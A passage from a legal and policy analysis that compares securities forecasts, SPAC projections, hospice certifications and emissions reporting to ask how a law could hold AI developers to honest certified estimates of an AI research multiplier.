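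Forecasting rose after the 1995 Act but fell after the 1999 ruling, although both made suits harder. One plausible explanation is that the Act specifically reduced companies' liability for wrong forecasts. Forecasts already had that protection by 1999, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling mostly protected companies' other statements, including statements that misled by omission. It gave companies less reason to warn investors while adding little protection for forecasts. If this is right, a lawmaker who wants more candid estimates should protect honest errors in the estimates and leave companies liable for misleading omissions.

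### A disputed result from state laws

A study of state laws seems to contradict Houston's study. In a *derivative suit*, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission before every such suit. Boards usually refuse because most of their members would be defendants.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, compared companies incorporated in these states with companies incorporated elsewhere. They found that forecasts increased by 12% on the logarithmic scale they used, or 29% in the raw number. A typical company in their sample gave about 0.8 forecasts a year, so a 29% increase is roughly one extra forecast every four years. Forecasts of both good and bad news became more common and more precise. The increase was concentrated in industries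 whose sales and profits are hard to predict, so it would be especially relevant to AI companies if it were real.

*The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (2021) gives good reason to doubt it. Toynbee reports that she and three colleagues found no significant effect of the laws on the number of suits in data on derivative suits from 1996 to 2015. If the laws didn't make suits rarer, researchers can't easily use them to study how companies respond to fewer suits. Managers might still have believed that the risk had fallen, so Toynbee's team also looked directly at disclosure. Small changes to the statistical model altered the results, and several of the outcomes had begun to change before the laws passed.

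Bourveau's team had checked for an earlier change in their own data and found none. But their forecast data started in 1998, so that result rests on only the last five states to adopt the laws and deserves much less weight than Houston's.

The table shows what each study found about the three outcomes.

| Study | Comparison | Number of forecasts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | After the 1995 Act, against before | Higher | – | No significant change |
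| Baginski and colleagues | Canada, against the United States | Higher | Higher | – |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | After a lawsuit, against before | Lower | Lower | No significant change |
| Houston's team (American Accounting Association) | Western states after the 1999 ruling, against other states | Lower | – | – |
| Bourveau and colleagues | States that limited derivative suits, against other states | Higher, but disputed | Higher, but disputed | – |

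### What companies write when warnings are compulsory

The safe harbor requires "meaningful" warnings, which should give companies a reason to write good ones. Most public companies could choose whether to list their risks in their annual reports until 2005, when the SEC required all but the smaller ones to do so. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared reports from 1996 to 2010 by 181 companies at high risk of being sued and 112 at low risk.

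The median high-risk company wrote 265 words about its risks in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company never wrote more than 600 words before the SEC's rule. It wrote much more afterward, but usually still less than half as much as the median high-risk company.

Longer warnings aren't necessarily more informative, so Nelson and Pritchard also measured how much text companies copied from the previous year. They broke each year's text into overlapping three-word sequences, then divided the number of sequences that appeared in both years by the number of different sequences in the two texts combined. Identical texts score 1, and texts from two different companies score about 0.02 on average. The median score was 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. If a company's text stays the same length, about 76% of its sequences also appeared the year before at a score of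 0.61, and about 87% at 0.77.

The SEC's rule forced low-risk companies to write new text in 2005, but they soon went back to copying as much as before. Their warnings did become easier to read. Before the rule, high-risk companies' warnings were more useful to investors than low-risk companies' warnings, in that longer ones better predicted more volatile shares over the following year. After the rule, the two groups did not differ significantly in this respect.

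Companies seem to treat compulsory warnings as legal protection. HKUST (2022), a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of companies that began listing their risks only when the SEC required it. These companies then made more forward-looking statements, and most of the increase was in optimistic ones. HKUST says this benefits investors by giving them more information. But companies may also have felt freer to exaggerate, and we can't tell which happened from the number of statements.

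### Optimistic projections from SPACs

The studies that found no loss of accuracy looked at companies that had to publish their actual profits soon after forecasting them. Companies that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) often made forecasts that nobody could check for years.

A SPAC is a company with no business of its own that raises money from the public, then looks for a private company to merge with. The merged company is listed on the stock exchange without a traditional initial public offering. Lawyers widely thought that the safe harbor protected a company's projections in such a merger, but not in an initial public offering.

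*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers twenty years of SPAC mergers. In 80% of them, the company gave at least one financial projection, whereas companies in traditional US offerings rarely give any. The average projection extended nearly four years ahead. TMC, a seabed mining company, gave estimates for 2046, about 25 years ahead (Insurance Journal, 2024).

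Where enough time had passed to check, companies had met only 35% of their revenue projections. Projections equally likely to be too high or too low would have been met about 50% of the time. On average, companies projected revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently gone public in the traditional way had grown by 41%.

Companies mostly stopped making long projections once the merger was complete. Only 38% gave any forecast in the following year, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead on average. This suggests the earlier projections were mainly meant to sell the deal.

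SPAC revenue forecasts seem to have influenced individual investors. Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, studied 480 SPAC mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022. When a company projected faster growth, individual investors bought more of its shares, but professional investors did not respond consistently. Companies with higher projections had worse share returns in the year after the merger. They were also more likely to miss their revenue targets, though this link weakened once the researchers accounted for past revenue.

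These companies were also more likely to face lawsuits alleging false statements, so exaggerating still carried legal risk despite the presumed safe harbor. Dambra and colleagues warn that they found only associations and can't show that the projections caused any of these outcomes.

This evidence also can't show how much of the optimism came from the safe harbor. A SPAC's founders typically receive a 20% stake that pays off only if a merger goes through, which gives them a strong reason to accept optimistic projections from the company they are buying. Blankespoor and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies of companies that forecast when going public in other countries, most of which found optimism. So companies selling shares tend to exaggerate even where American law doesn't apply. But the safe harbor probably made companies merging with SPACs, and their lawyers, much more willing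 to publish long projections.

SEC rules that took effect in July 2024 ended SPACs' access to the safe harbor by redefining "blank check company", a category the safe harbor already excluded, to include them. A company that merges with a SPAC must now register the deal jointly with it, which exposes the company to liability under Section 11 (Cooley PubCo, 2024).

The rules didn't end SPACs. According to PitchBook's *SPACs at VC's Gate* (2026), the number of new SPACs fell from 550 in 2021 to 28 in 2023, before the rules, and rose to 123 in 2025, after them. No published study yet appears to examine whether projections have become shorter or more accurate.

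A financial model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* estimates that the rules save less sophisticated investors about $5.75 billion by blocking some bad mergers. But it also estimates that they reduce the value of private companies by $9.80 billion by making SPACs a less attractive way to go public. The estimated net cost to market participants is about $4 billion, though investors who lost money on extravagant projections might still prefer the rules.

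### From earnings forecasts to a compulsory multiplier

An officer who must report an AI research multiplier can't respond to legal risk by staying silent. The evidence on whether companies forecast is therefore more relevant to voluntary steps, such as running a better staff survey than the law requires or saying publicly that a factor of 2 was plausible, as Anthropic told METR privately. Compulsory disclosure could also discourage a company from investigating. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, a theoretical paper, argues that firms learn more about their products' dangers when they can keep bad findings to themselves.

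Fear of being sued over silence leads companies to warn early about bad earnings because the results will come out anyway. A developer that reports a multiplier of 1.9 when its analysts believe it is 2.1 faces no date when the higher estimate must come out. A whistleblower or an outside evaluator might expose the gap, but the developer could reasonably expect that nobody would. So legal risk is less likely to produce early warnings about the multiplier than about earnings, unless the law gives someone access to the company's internal estimates.

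The findings on precision carry over better, because an officer who must report a figure can still make it vague. If the form allows a range, reporting "between 1.2 and 3" is safer than reporting 1.9. Researchers could infer that companies' earnings forecasts had become less informative, because the ranges widened while accuracy stayed the same. But a wide range for the multiplier may reflect real uncertainty, as the spread of METR's estimates for Anthropic suggests. A regulator couldn't tell from the form whether the company was uncertain or evasive, and would have to look at the estimates the company used internally.

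Vague forecasts also give less legal protection than they might seem to. HKUST reports that 57% of securities class actions filed between 2004 and 2018 involved allegedly misleading forward-looking statements made in words rather than numbers.

The reassuring findings on accuracy are the least applicable to the speedup multiplier. In the study of the 1995 Act, a technology company that exaggerated its earnings forecast would have had to publish the real figure soon afterwards, and investors might then have trusted its next forecast less. The SPAC projections are a closer comparison, because the people making them had a strong interest in the figures, which could not be checked for years. The multiplier may never be checked. But a SPAC's founders nearly always gain from a high number, whereas a developer near a legal threshold may prefer a low one.

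We also can't infer much about what a handful of AI developers will do from an average effect of 6% across hundreds of companies, especially when each developer has a different relationship with its regulator and its investors.

The risk lists are the only compulsory statements in this research, and they suggest that a mandate alone will produce more text, much of it copied. A regulator could detect copying in developers' explanations of their multipliers by running Nelson and Pritchard's copying test on each quarter's filing. If a developer's AI tools have changed a lot since the last quarter but its explanation of their effect has not, the regulator has good reason to ask for the underlying data.

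## Doctors who certify that a patient has six months to live

Most companies in those studies could choose whether to forecast, but hospice doctors in the United States must do so if they want Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, to pay for the care. They must certify that the patient has six months or less to live if the illness runs its normal course. Medicare's administrators concede that nobody can predict this exactly, but a hospice that knowingly bills Medicare on a false certification can owe three times the government's loss.

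Courts disagree about whether another doctor's contrary opinion is enough to prove that a forecast of how long a patient will live was a false statement. Courts do agree that the hospice must also have known it was false, but the law's definition of knowing includes some people who deliberately avoided finding out.

### What the doctor signs

Hospice staff relieve a dying patient's pain and symptoms instead of trying to cure the illness. As Judge Julie Carnes explained in *United States v. AseraCare, Inc.* (2019), the patient's own doctor, if there is one, and the hospice's medical director must each certify at the start, based on their "clinical judgment", that the patient is terminally ill. The certification lasts 90 days. A hospice doctor can renew it for further periods of 60 or 90 days for as long as the forecast still seems right.

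Medical records that support the forecast must accompany the doctor's signed certification, and the doctor must consider the diagnosis, the patient's other conditions and current medical findings. Since October 2009, the doctor has also had to write a short explanation specific to the patient, without check boxes or standard wording. But Medicare has declined to set clinical benchmarks that every patient must meet, and it removed the word "criteria" from a draft rule to avoid implying that it had.

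A patient who lives longer than six months doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Suppose a doctor certifies 100 patients who each have a 70% chance of dying within six months, and that the survivors face the same odds over the next six months. About 30 patients will be alive after six months and 9 after a year, even though the doctor judged all 100 correctly. As with the AI research multiplier, an enforcer who doubts the certification has no true value to compare it with, and has to find another expert.

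Enforcers usually do this long after Medicare has paid. Palmetto, a contractor that processes hospice claims, paid many of them after an automated check, without anyone reading the medical records.

### What counts as knowing

The False Claims Act is the main law against false bills to the federal government. Congress passed it in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the government during the Civil War. Private citizens, often former employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Whoever sues must prove that the claim was false, that the defendant knew this, that the falsehood was material, and that it caused the government to pay.

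The Act defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court described deliberately ignorant defendants as those who are aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoid checking. Reckless defendants are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false but submit it anyway. A defendant can act "knowingly" without intending to defraud the government.

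This standard gives the speaker less protection than the PSLRA's actual-knowledge standard for forecasts. The chief executive who approved a multiplier of 1.8 without asking the analysts was protected under the PSLRA, but might not be under the False Claims Act if the executive suspected they had a higher figure.

### The sample of patients in AseraCare

AseraCare ran about 60 hospices in 19 states and got about 95% of its revenue from Medicare. Three former employees sued it in 2008, and the government joined the case. The government alleged that managers set aggressive monthly quotas for new patients and discouraged doctors from taking a meaningful part in deciding who was eligible.

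The government identified about 2,180 patients for whom AseraCare had billed for at least 365 consecutive days of care, and sampled 223 of them. Its medical expert, Solomon Liao, read their records and concluded that 123 had been ineligible. The government planned to extrapolate from these patients to the rest of the 2,180. Everyone in the group had outlived the original forecast, so the sample would have contained some apparent mistakes even if AseraCare's doctors had judged perfectly.

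The judge split the trial in two, so that the jury would decide whether the certifications were false before hearing most of the evidence about what AseraCare knew. For eight weeks, jurors heard from experts who had read the same records and disagreed. The experts used different approaches, both of which the law allowed. Liao compared each patient with published guidelines for particular illnesses. AseraCare's experts also considered the guidelines, but gave more weight to the patient's whole history and combination of ailments.

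One patient, Elsin K., entered hospice with a general decline due to old age. She left and returned as her health changed, and died in an AseraCare facility after more than a year as a patient. Liao thought she had long-standing illnesses but was "overall rather stable, if not improving". Gail Cooney, an expert for AseraCare, saw a steady decline, with less mobility and more pain, and judged her terminally ill throughout.

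Liao also changed his mind about some of the patients during the case. He testified that his old and new opinions were both accurate "to a reasonable degree of certainty", and explained that he wasn't the same physician in 2013 as in 2010. He never testified that no reasonable doctor could have certified the patients.

The jury found that AseraCare had submitted false claims for 104 of the 123 patients. The judge then decided that she should have told the jury that a difference of opinion between doctors isn't enough to make a claim false. She ordered a new trial, then canceled it and ruled for AseraCare because the government had no other evidence of falsity.

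The appeals court in Atlanta agreed with her about the law. Judge Carnes wrote that a "properly formed and sincerely held clinical judgment" isn't untrue just because another doctor later disagrees with it, and cited the Supreme Court's discussion of sincere opinions in *Omnicare*.

A certification can still be false if the doctor didn't believe it, or signed it without looking at the records or otherwise learning about the patient's condition. It can also be false if the doctor relied on information that he or she knew, or had reason to know, was incorrect, or if no reasonable doctor could have reached that judgment from the records. Applied to the officer's form, the same rule would cover a figure the officer didn't believe, a method with no basis and some data errors, but not an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong.

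AseraCare didn't win outright, because some of its doctors may not have exercised any judgment. A former manager testified that she typically gave one doctor a stack of papers, which he simply signed. Another former employee recalled a doctor who nodded off while signing. The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider the case with all this evidence, but said the government would have to connect it to the 123 patients.

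The government objected that this rule would protect sloppy hospices that could justify their certifications afterward. "That may well be," Carnes replied, but Congress or Medicare could solve the problem by setting stricter criteria. She also pointed out that Medicare can refuse to pay for care that it doesn't consider reasonable and necessary. An AI regulator could similarly use its own estimate of 2.1 to decide whether a developer has a legal duty, and penalize the developer for reporting 1.9 only if that figure was dishonest or baseless.

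The ruling applies to judgments, and Carnes distinguished it from a case about a cardiologist who had reported severe blockages in patients' arteries. Experts who looked at the same scans said the blockages weren't there. Whether an artery is blocked doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a jury could decide that the cardiologist had lied about a fact. The multiplier also concerns something that has already happened, but a second expert has nothing like a scan to check it against.

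### Letting a jury weigh the experts

About six months later, the appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with the one in Atlanta. Former employees of Care Alternatives, a New Jersey hospice company, had accused it of admitting ineligible patients. Their expert, Dr. Jayes, examined 47 patients' records and thought they did not support 35% of the certification periods. The company's expert, Dr. Hughes, thought a reasonable doctor could have certified every one. The trial judge dismissed the case as a mere difference of opinion.

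Judge Greenaway, in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020), held that a jury should weigh the two experts' opinions. In his view, a claim is false if it doesn't meet Medicare's conditions for payment, whether or not anyone is to blame. One condition is that the records support the forecast, so an expert who says they don't gives the jury evidence that the claim is false. Doctors who make honest mistakes are protected separately, because the accuser must also prove that the hospice knew the claim was false.

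Greenaway was right to separate those two questions. In deciding whether the certifications were false, the trial judge in *AseraCare* had refused to consider evidence that doctors signed papers without reading them, partly because the government had labeled that evidence as background. But Carnes's rule fits the hospice law better on the main point. If the law requires a doctor's judgment, a second doctor's disagreement doesn't show that the first failed to give one.

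The two courts might have reached the same result in *Care Alternatives*. Jayes said any reasonable doctor would have agreed with him about the disputed periods, which Liao never said about AseraCare's patients. Carnes accepted that such expert evidence can prove a certification false.

The disagreement mainly affects how early a defendant can win. Under the Atlanta court's rule, a hospice can end the case before trial if its accuser's only evidence is an expert who disagrees with the certifying doctor. Under the Philadelphia court's rule, the hospice has to litigate what it knew, which can mean handing over emails and having its executives testify. For this reason, the law firm Troutman (2021) advised health-care providers to focus their defense on knowledge. An honest hospice should win under both rules, but may settle if winning is too expensive.

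These cases can last many years. The employees in *Care Alternatives* sued in 2008. After Greenaway's decision, the trial judge dismissed the suit again on other grounds, and the appeals court revived it again, according to the law firm AGG's *Third Circuit Resurrects FCA Lawsuit Against Hospice Due to Disputed Materiality*.

The Ninth Circuit also rejected the Eleventh Circuit's approach, according to Akin Gump's *When Can Opinions be False and Result in False Claims Act Liability*. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the split in 2021, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Healthcare Fraud & Abuse Review 2021*. The Court's 2023 *SuperValu* decision concerned knowledge rather than falsity, so the split appears to remain.

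### What the pharmacies believed

SuperValu and Safeway ran pharmacies that billed Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. These programs often paid no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price for a drug. After Walmart began selling many drugs for $4 in 2006, both companies offered discounts to compete, but kept reporting their higher retail prices. SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach". According to the whistleblowers' evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108.

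The appeals court in Chicago ruled for the companies. It said that someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail price, so it didn't matter whether the companies had read it that way.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in June 2023. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, so a company can't escape liability with a reasonable interpretation that it didn't hold at the time. Within days, the government used the opinion against the insurer Cigna, attaching a copy to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023). Cigna had argued that some of the rules on certifying its data were ambiguous.

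Thomas imagined a driver who sees a sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the other cars are going 48. If the driver is then caught speeding, arguing that somebody else might have thought the sign allowed 80 would not help.

This rule also protects people who honestly misread an unclear requirement. Thomas left open whether a defendant could be reckless by failing to notice an obvious risk. If so, sincerity would be a weaker defense.

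SuperValu later won anyway, after a jury found in March 2025 that it had knowingly submitted false claims but that these had not caused the government any damages (Lindsay, Yoon and colleagues, *The Verdict Is In*, 2025). An appeal was pending in March 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). A law on AI reporting would need a different approach to harm, because a false multiplier could badly mislead a regulator without costing the government any money.

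### Choosing not to know

Courts often call deliberate ignorance *willful blindness*. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, bought one there, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling its fryers to an American company.

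Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough. A person is willfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk doesn't qualify. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to let Pentalpha deny knowledge later.

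Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness isn't knowledge and that courts shouldn't accept it when a law requires knowledge. He also suggested that how much people are to blame for not looking may depend on their reasons.

A deliberate-ignorance rule removes most of an officer's reason to avoid the analysts, because an officer who avoids their answer is as liable as one who reads it. An officer would be acting much like Pentalpha if, after an early draft put the multiplier at 2.2, the officer told the analysts to send nothing more until the form was filed with 1.9 on it.

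A developer that never starts a study is a harder case. The most informative study might be an experiment like METR's, but the more AI helps, the more work the developer loses by making researchers go without it. A developer could decline to run such an experiment for that reason alone.

Someone can avoid looking at SEB's patent or a hospice patient's records because they already exist, but nobody knows the result of an experiment that hasn't been run. Under *Global-Tech*, an enforcer would need to show that the developer already thought a higher figure was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Canceling a study after alarming early results might meet that standard, but never having planned one probably would not.

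The wording in *SuperValu* might cover slightly more conduct, because it requires only awareness of a substantial risk and an intentional failure to check. But the Court cited *Global-Tech* for that definition, so it may not have meant to change the test. Either way, a jury would have to decide whether the developer skipped the study because of its cost or for fear of the answer.

A developer can't safely certify a number it has no basis for. Thomas quoted an older rule that people commit fraud if they assert something as fact while aware that they neither know nor believe it. But a cheap staff survey could give the developer an honest belief, and a better study would only risk undermining it. A deliberate-ignorance standard therefore discourages companies from hiding results but does little to make them produce any. The hospice rules address this problem by specifying what a doctor must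 consider and write down. An AI law could similarly require every developer to run a particular survey or experiment each quarter.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2" as a certified judgment

Suppose that a law had required Anthropic to certify its August 2026 statement, and that the law used the False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly". (The Act itself concerns government money, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary safety report.)

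Under *AseraCare*, Anthropic would probably win early. Its statement matched its own estimate, which rested on evidence, and METR's estimates varied widely with the method. METR's criticism was also weaker than Liao's, because METR thought it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, while Liao concluded that the patients were ineligible. But a court would apply *AseraCare* only if the law required the developer to state its judgment. If the law required the multiplier to be below 2, the court might treat the statement as a factual claim, even if it were hard to check.

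Under *Care Alternatives*, an expert who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, such as Cotra, could testify that the statement was false, and a jury could agree. If the law also required supporting documents, the jury would see the doubts in Anthropic's private report. Anthropic would then have to rely on the knowledge requirement.

*SuperValu* would help it there, because it seems to have believed what it said. It could also defend its strict reading of its own threshold, under which AI alone must double the pace, if it held that reading at the time. Its April statement, made before the dispute, suggests that it did.

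The danger for Anthropic is a finding of recklessness. Under the invented bell curve from earlier, it would have put the chance that the multiplier had reached 2 at 37%, so it would have been conscious of a substantial risk that a flat "not yet" was false. It could argue that the risk was justified because it was legally required to answer and nobody could be certain of the answer. But it could have avoided most of the risk by certifying what it wrote privately, that its best estimate was just below 2 and the true figure might be higher. A developer that had never worked out the odds could more easily deny being conscious of the risk, so careful analysis can put a developer at a disadvantage under a recklessness standard when the form has no room for uncertainty.

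A charge of willful blindness against Anthropic would be weak, because Anthropic showed METR its private report, whereas Pentalpha hid the crucial fact from its lawyer. The charge might also fail against a developer that certified the same sentence without looking into the question, because that developer might never have suspected that the answer was 2. *AseraCare* would be more useful against that developer. A doctor who signs without learning about the patient has made no clinical judgment, and a court could say the same of a developer that certifies an estimate it never made.

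## Certified estimates of pollution and greenhouse gases

Medicare tells hospice doctors what to consider and write down, but leaves the forecast to their judgment. Pollution regulators handle far more estimates, because factories rarely meter everything they emit. Thousands of US plants estimate their emissions every year, and a manager at each one certifies the result.

Some of these laws require only that the estimate be reasonable. Others prescribe a formula, so the signer certifies mainly that they followed it. A formula is much easier to enforce, but people have to trust it, and nobody has a trusted formula for the AI research multiplier.

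### Reasonable estimates of toxic releases

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring American plants to tell the public about the toxic chemicals they handle. Plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

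The law lets plants use data they already collect for other reasons, or make "reasonable estimates" where such data aren't readily available. They don't have to install monitors for this. Suppose a plant buys 50,000 pounds of a solvent in a year. Its engineers calculate that 38,000 pounds ended up in the product, and its shipping records show that 7,000 left as waste. The remaining 5,000 pounds must have evaporated, so the plant reports that amount.

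The plant reports on the form which kind of method it used, such as monitoring, a subtraction like this one, or a published average. For most chemicals, it can tick a range, such as 11 to 499 pounds, instead of giving a number, but only if it released less than 1,000 pounds. EPA publishes guidance on how to estimate, but tells plants to use their own information and knowledge of their processes when they have it.

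A senior manager signs the form, certifying that, to the best of his or her knowledge and belief, the information is true and complete, and that the amounts are accurate "based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer of the report". This wording, taken from a copy of the rule on a website of NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, combines two of those considered for the officer's form. It covers the manager's belief as well as the method, so a manager who has two reasonable estimates and reports the one he or she doesn't believe may be making a false certification.

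EPA can impose civil penalties without proving intent to mislead. The maximum is now more than $70,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. The plant's duty is to make a reasonable estimate, so a reasonable estimate that turns out to be wrong isn't a violation. In practice the standard is close to negligence, not strict liability.

EPA's enforcement policy for the inventory likewise treats failing to make a reasonable estimate, or failing to use readily available information, as a violation. EPA could penalize the plant in the example if it had reported zero because nobody could smell any solvent, even though its accounts department had the purchase records. Suppose instead that a better test later shows that only 36,000 pounds stayed in the product. The true release was then 7,000 pounds, so an error of about 5% in one input made the reported figure 2,000 pounds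 too low. The policy lets a plant correct its report without penalty if the information is new and the plant can show that its first estimate was reasonable.

### Do the reported figures match the air?

EPA seldom checks these estimates against measurements. Most plants have a reason to report low numbers, because journalists and neighbors use the inventory to rank polluters. De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's pollution monitors. Plants reported large drops over time, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

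This doesn't prove that the plants were lying. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report. If reporting plants produce half of a chemical in the local air and really cut their emissions by 40%, the concentration falls by only 20%. A plant can also report a drop because it changed its estimation method, even if its emissions stayed the same. But if many plants were deliberately understating their emissions by a bit more each year, the data would look much like this.

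De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits. In many sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The monitor readings followed a declining pattern of this kind, so one would expect the plants' reports to follow it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

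In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahren, Iverson and colleagues applied the digit test to lead reports from before and after a change in regulation, and concluded that the reports had become more accurate. They treated the improvement as something that needed explaining. Across the whole inventory, the digits fit Benford's law reasonably well, so plants are probably not making up their numbers on a large scale.

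But the digit test cannot detect consistent underreporting. If every plant worked out its emissions honestly and then reported 70% of the result, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. The comparison with monitors is the better test of bias, and it gave the more worrying result.

Neither test would work on the AI research multiplier. A handful of developers reporting numbers between 1 and 4 would provide too little data for a digit test, and nothing measures research speed independently the way monitors measure air pollution. The nearest substitute is an outside evaluator such as METR, whose estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A law that allowed any reasonable estimate of the multiplier would therefore probably make the inventory's problem worse, because most of the figures would be defensible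 but nobody could tell whether they were biased in one direction.

### Prescribed formulas for greenhouse gases

EPA left less to judgment when it created the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2009. About 8,200 large emitters report under it, according to Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. The rules, known as Part 98, prescribe how each type of facility must calculate its emissions. For a small boiler, the simplest permitted formula is

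CO2 (metric tons) = 0.001 × fuel burned × heat content × emission factor.

An *emission factor* is a precalculated average of the pollution released per unit of activity. A plant that burns a billion cubic feet of natural gas would report about 54,400 tons of carbon dioxide, using EPA's default values of 0.001026 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat per cubic foot and 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. Larger fuel-burning units generally have to measure the heat or carbon content of their fuel, and some have to monitor the gas in the chimney.

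Part 98 also covers gaps in the data. If a plant misses a measurement of its fuel's carbon content, it generally substitutes the average of the last valid measurement before the gap and the first one after it. EPA's older acid rain program is harsher on power plants. The longer a plant's monitors are out of order, the higher the emissions it has to assume for the missing hours, up to the maximum it could have emitted, so it may have to report more pollution than it caused.

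A representative of the facility certifies each report under 40 CFR 98.4(e). The representative must personally examine the report and question the people primarily responsible for the data, then certify that the information is "to the best of my knowledge and belief true, accurate, and complete". Many of the numbers are estimates, but the certification doesn't mention estimates. It includes a warning that false statements can lead to fines and imprisonment.

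People sign this because the formula gives "accurate" a workable meaning. Disputes about the number are then mostly about whether the plant followed the specified method, and Part 98 lists failing to calculate emissions by that method as a violation. An inspector who doubts the 54,400 tons can check the gas meter, the default values and the multiplication without having to find out how much carbon dioxide actually left the chimney. If the plant's gas contained slightly more carbon than average, the figure is slightly too low, but the plant has still done what the rule required.

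This changes how the law treats each error from the officer's form. The company is no longer responsible for an honest miss caused by the formula. A baseless method can hardly occur, because EPA chose the method and is to blame if it is a bad one. A data error is still a violation, but it is easy to find, and the facility generally has 45 days after discovering a substantive error to correct it.

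Prescribed formulas are most lenient toward a company that doesn't believe its own figure. Suppose an operator of gas wells knows from its own aerial surveys that it leaks twice as much methane as the formula gives. If the rule doesn't require the operator to use the surveys, it has a strong argument that the lower figure is "accurate" in the rule's sense. Scientists who measure methane from aircraft have repeatedly found more of it over oil and gas fields than standard formulas predict. EPA revised its methane formulas in 2024 to rely more on measurements.

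If companies can choose between a standard formula and their own measurements, each will use whichever it expects to give the lower figure, so the total will be too low even if everyone reports honestly.

A prescribed method also gives companies a reason to lobby over the formula. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) says the oil and gas industry tried to weaken methane reporting while preserving the federal system. Such lobbying is at least more visible than thousands of companies each skewing their own estimates, because EPA has to publish changes to a formula and invite comments on them.

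The program may not last, because EPA proposed in September 2025 to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of facility. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the next deadline from March 31 to October 30, 2026, to give the agency time to finish the rulemaking. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* reports that EPA received many industry comments in favor of keeping at least part of the program. EPA does not appear to have issued a final repeal, so companies must still report but don't know for how long.

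### California's good-faith protection

Companies can calculate emissions from their own boilers fairly well. They know much less about their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which California's SB 253 also requires them to report. The law applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. A court estimated that it covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

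SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. *Scope 1* covers sources the company owns or controls, such as furnaces and trucks. *Scope 2* covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. *Scope 3* covers everything else connected with its business, including the production of its materials and customers' use of its products. The law requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that many already used voluntarily (Environmental Defense Fund, 2026).

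The protocol allows much rougher estimates for scope 3 than EPA allows for a boiler. A company that spends $10 million on steel might multiply that by an industry average of, say, 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar and report 20,000 metric tons. If its supplier melts scrap in electric furnaces, the true figure could be a quarter of that. Because the protocol permits generic data like this, a company can follow it and still report a very inaccurate figure, so California added a safe harbor.

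Under California's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023), the state can fine a company up to $500,000 a year, but not for a scope 3 misstatement that the company made with a reasonable basis and disclosed in good faith. The exemption has nearly the same wording as Rule 175, the SEC's safe harbor for forecasts, but it covers estimates of past emissions. This exemption is the closest existing model for a law on the AI research multiplier.

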